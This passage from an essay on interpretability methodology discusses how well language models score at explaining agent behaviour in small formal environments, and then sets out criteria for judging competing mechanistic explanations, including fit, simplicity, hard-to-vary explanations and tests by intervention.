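| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

The averages combine very different scores on individual tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 0.59 on job scheduling, where random guessing scored 0.53.

The scores probably include partial credit, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of answers were correct. Gross and Spieker describe the scores as shares of tests passed, with exact matching for probabilities. That description must be incomplete, because random guesses scored between 0.40 and 0.75 on the question about the probability of success, and they would almost never match an exact fraction. In three environments, every score on the questions that compare two states was exactly 0 or 1. This suggests very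 few test cases, so the smallest model's score below random guessing is weak evidence that it is worse than chance. When the researchers chose states at random instead of favouring difficult ones, the model scored 0.55 and guessing scored 0.54.

Passing such a test is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. A language model may correctly answer that turning left is best and still be wrong about why the agent turned left, since the agent might always turn left. The questions are about the best possible behaviour in the environment, although the same method could compute probabilities for a particular agent. The method requires a complete formal model, so applying the results elsewhere assumes that a language model that explains small puzzles well will also explain larger systems well.

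### When the tests disagree

Researchers have published two explanations of the same small network that both looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* uses this case to argue for explicit criteria, which it calls explanatory virtues and takes from the philosophy of science. They include:

- fit, the probability that an explanation gives to the data used to build it
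- fruitfulness, the probability it gives to new data
- simplicity, which can mean few parts, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation
- falsifiability, which requires testable predictions
- unification, the ability to explain several observations together better than one at a time

The different forms of simplicity can conflict. An explanation that mentions a single neuron has few parts, but describing what the neuron computes may take pages.

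Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small edit would increase

log(fit) − complexity

With both terms in bits, this is the negative of the total in surprise accounting, so both approaches favour the same explanations. The circuit example shows why a test based on small edits may not be enough. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by only 0.08 bits. If the pattern had taken one more bit to describe, somebody who added one pattern at a time and kept only improvements would have stopped at 107 bits and never found the 23-bit explanation.

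Choosing the simplest explanation can also mean choosing one that fails under intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Both are simpler than an explanation that mentions A and B, but neither is simpler than the other because the units play identical roles. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation with only B gets wrong, and the same experiment on B rules out the explanation with only A. The explanation that mentions both units predicts the output correctly in both experiments.

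The conflict disappears if the data to explain include the results of interventions. The shorter explanations then fit too badly for their brevity to compensate. This works because the example is small enough that we know which interventions to try. In a large network, backup pathways may matter only in some contexts, and finding an intervention that reveals them is an unsolved problem.

*Evaluating Explanations* doesn't specify how to weigh one virtue against another, and recommends looking for explanations that can't improve on one without getting worse on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure errors. If several explanations then do equally well, researchers should report all of them. The second paper's advice seems more useful, because the right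 weight for each test depends on the purpose. A lender forecasting next month's approvals from the same population could use a description based on x₁ alone for either of the models at the start of this section, but would need to know which model it has to advise applicants whether to raise x₂.
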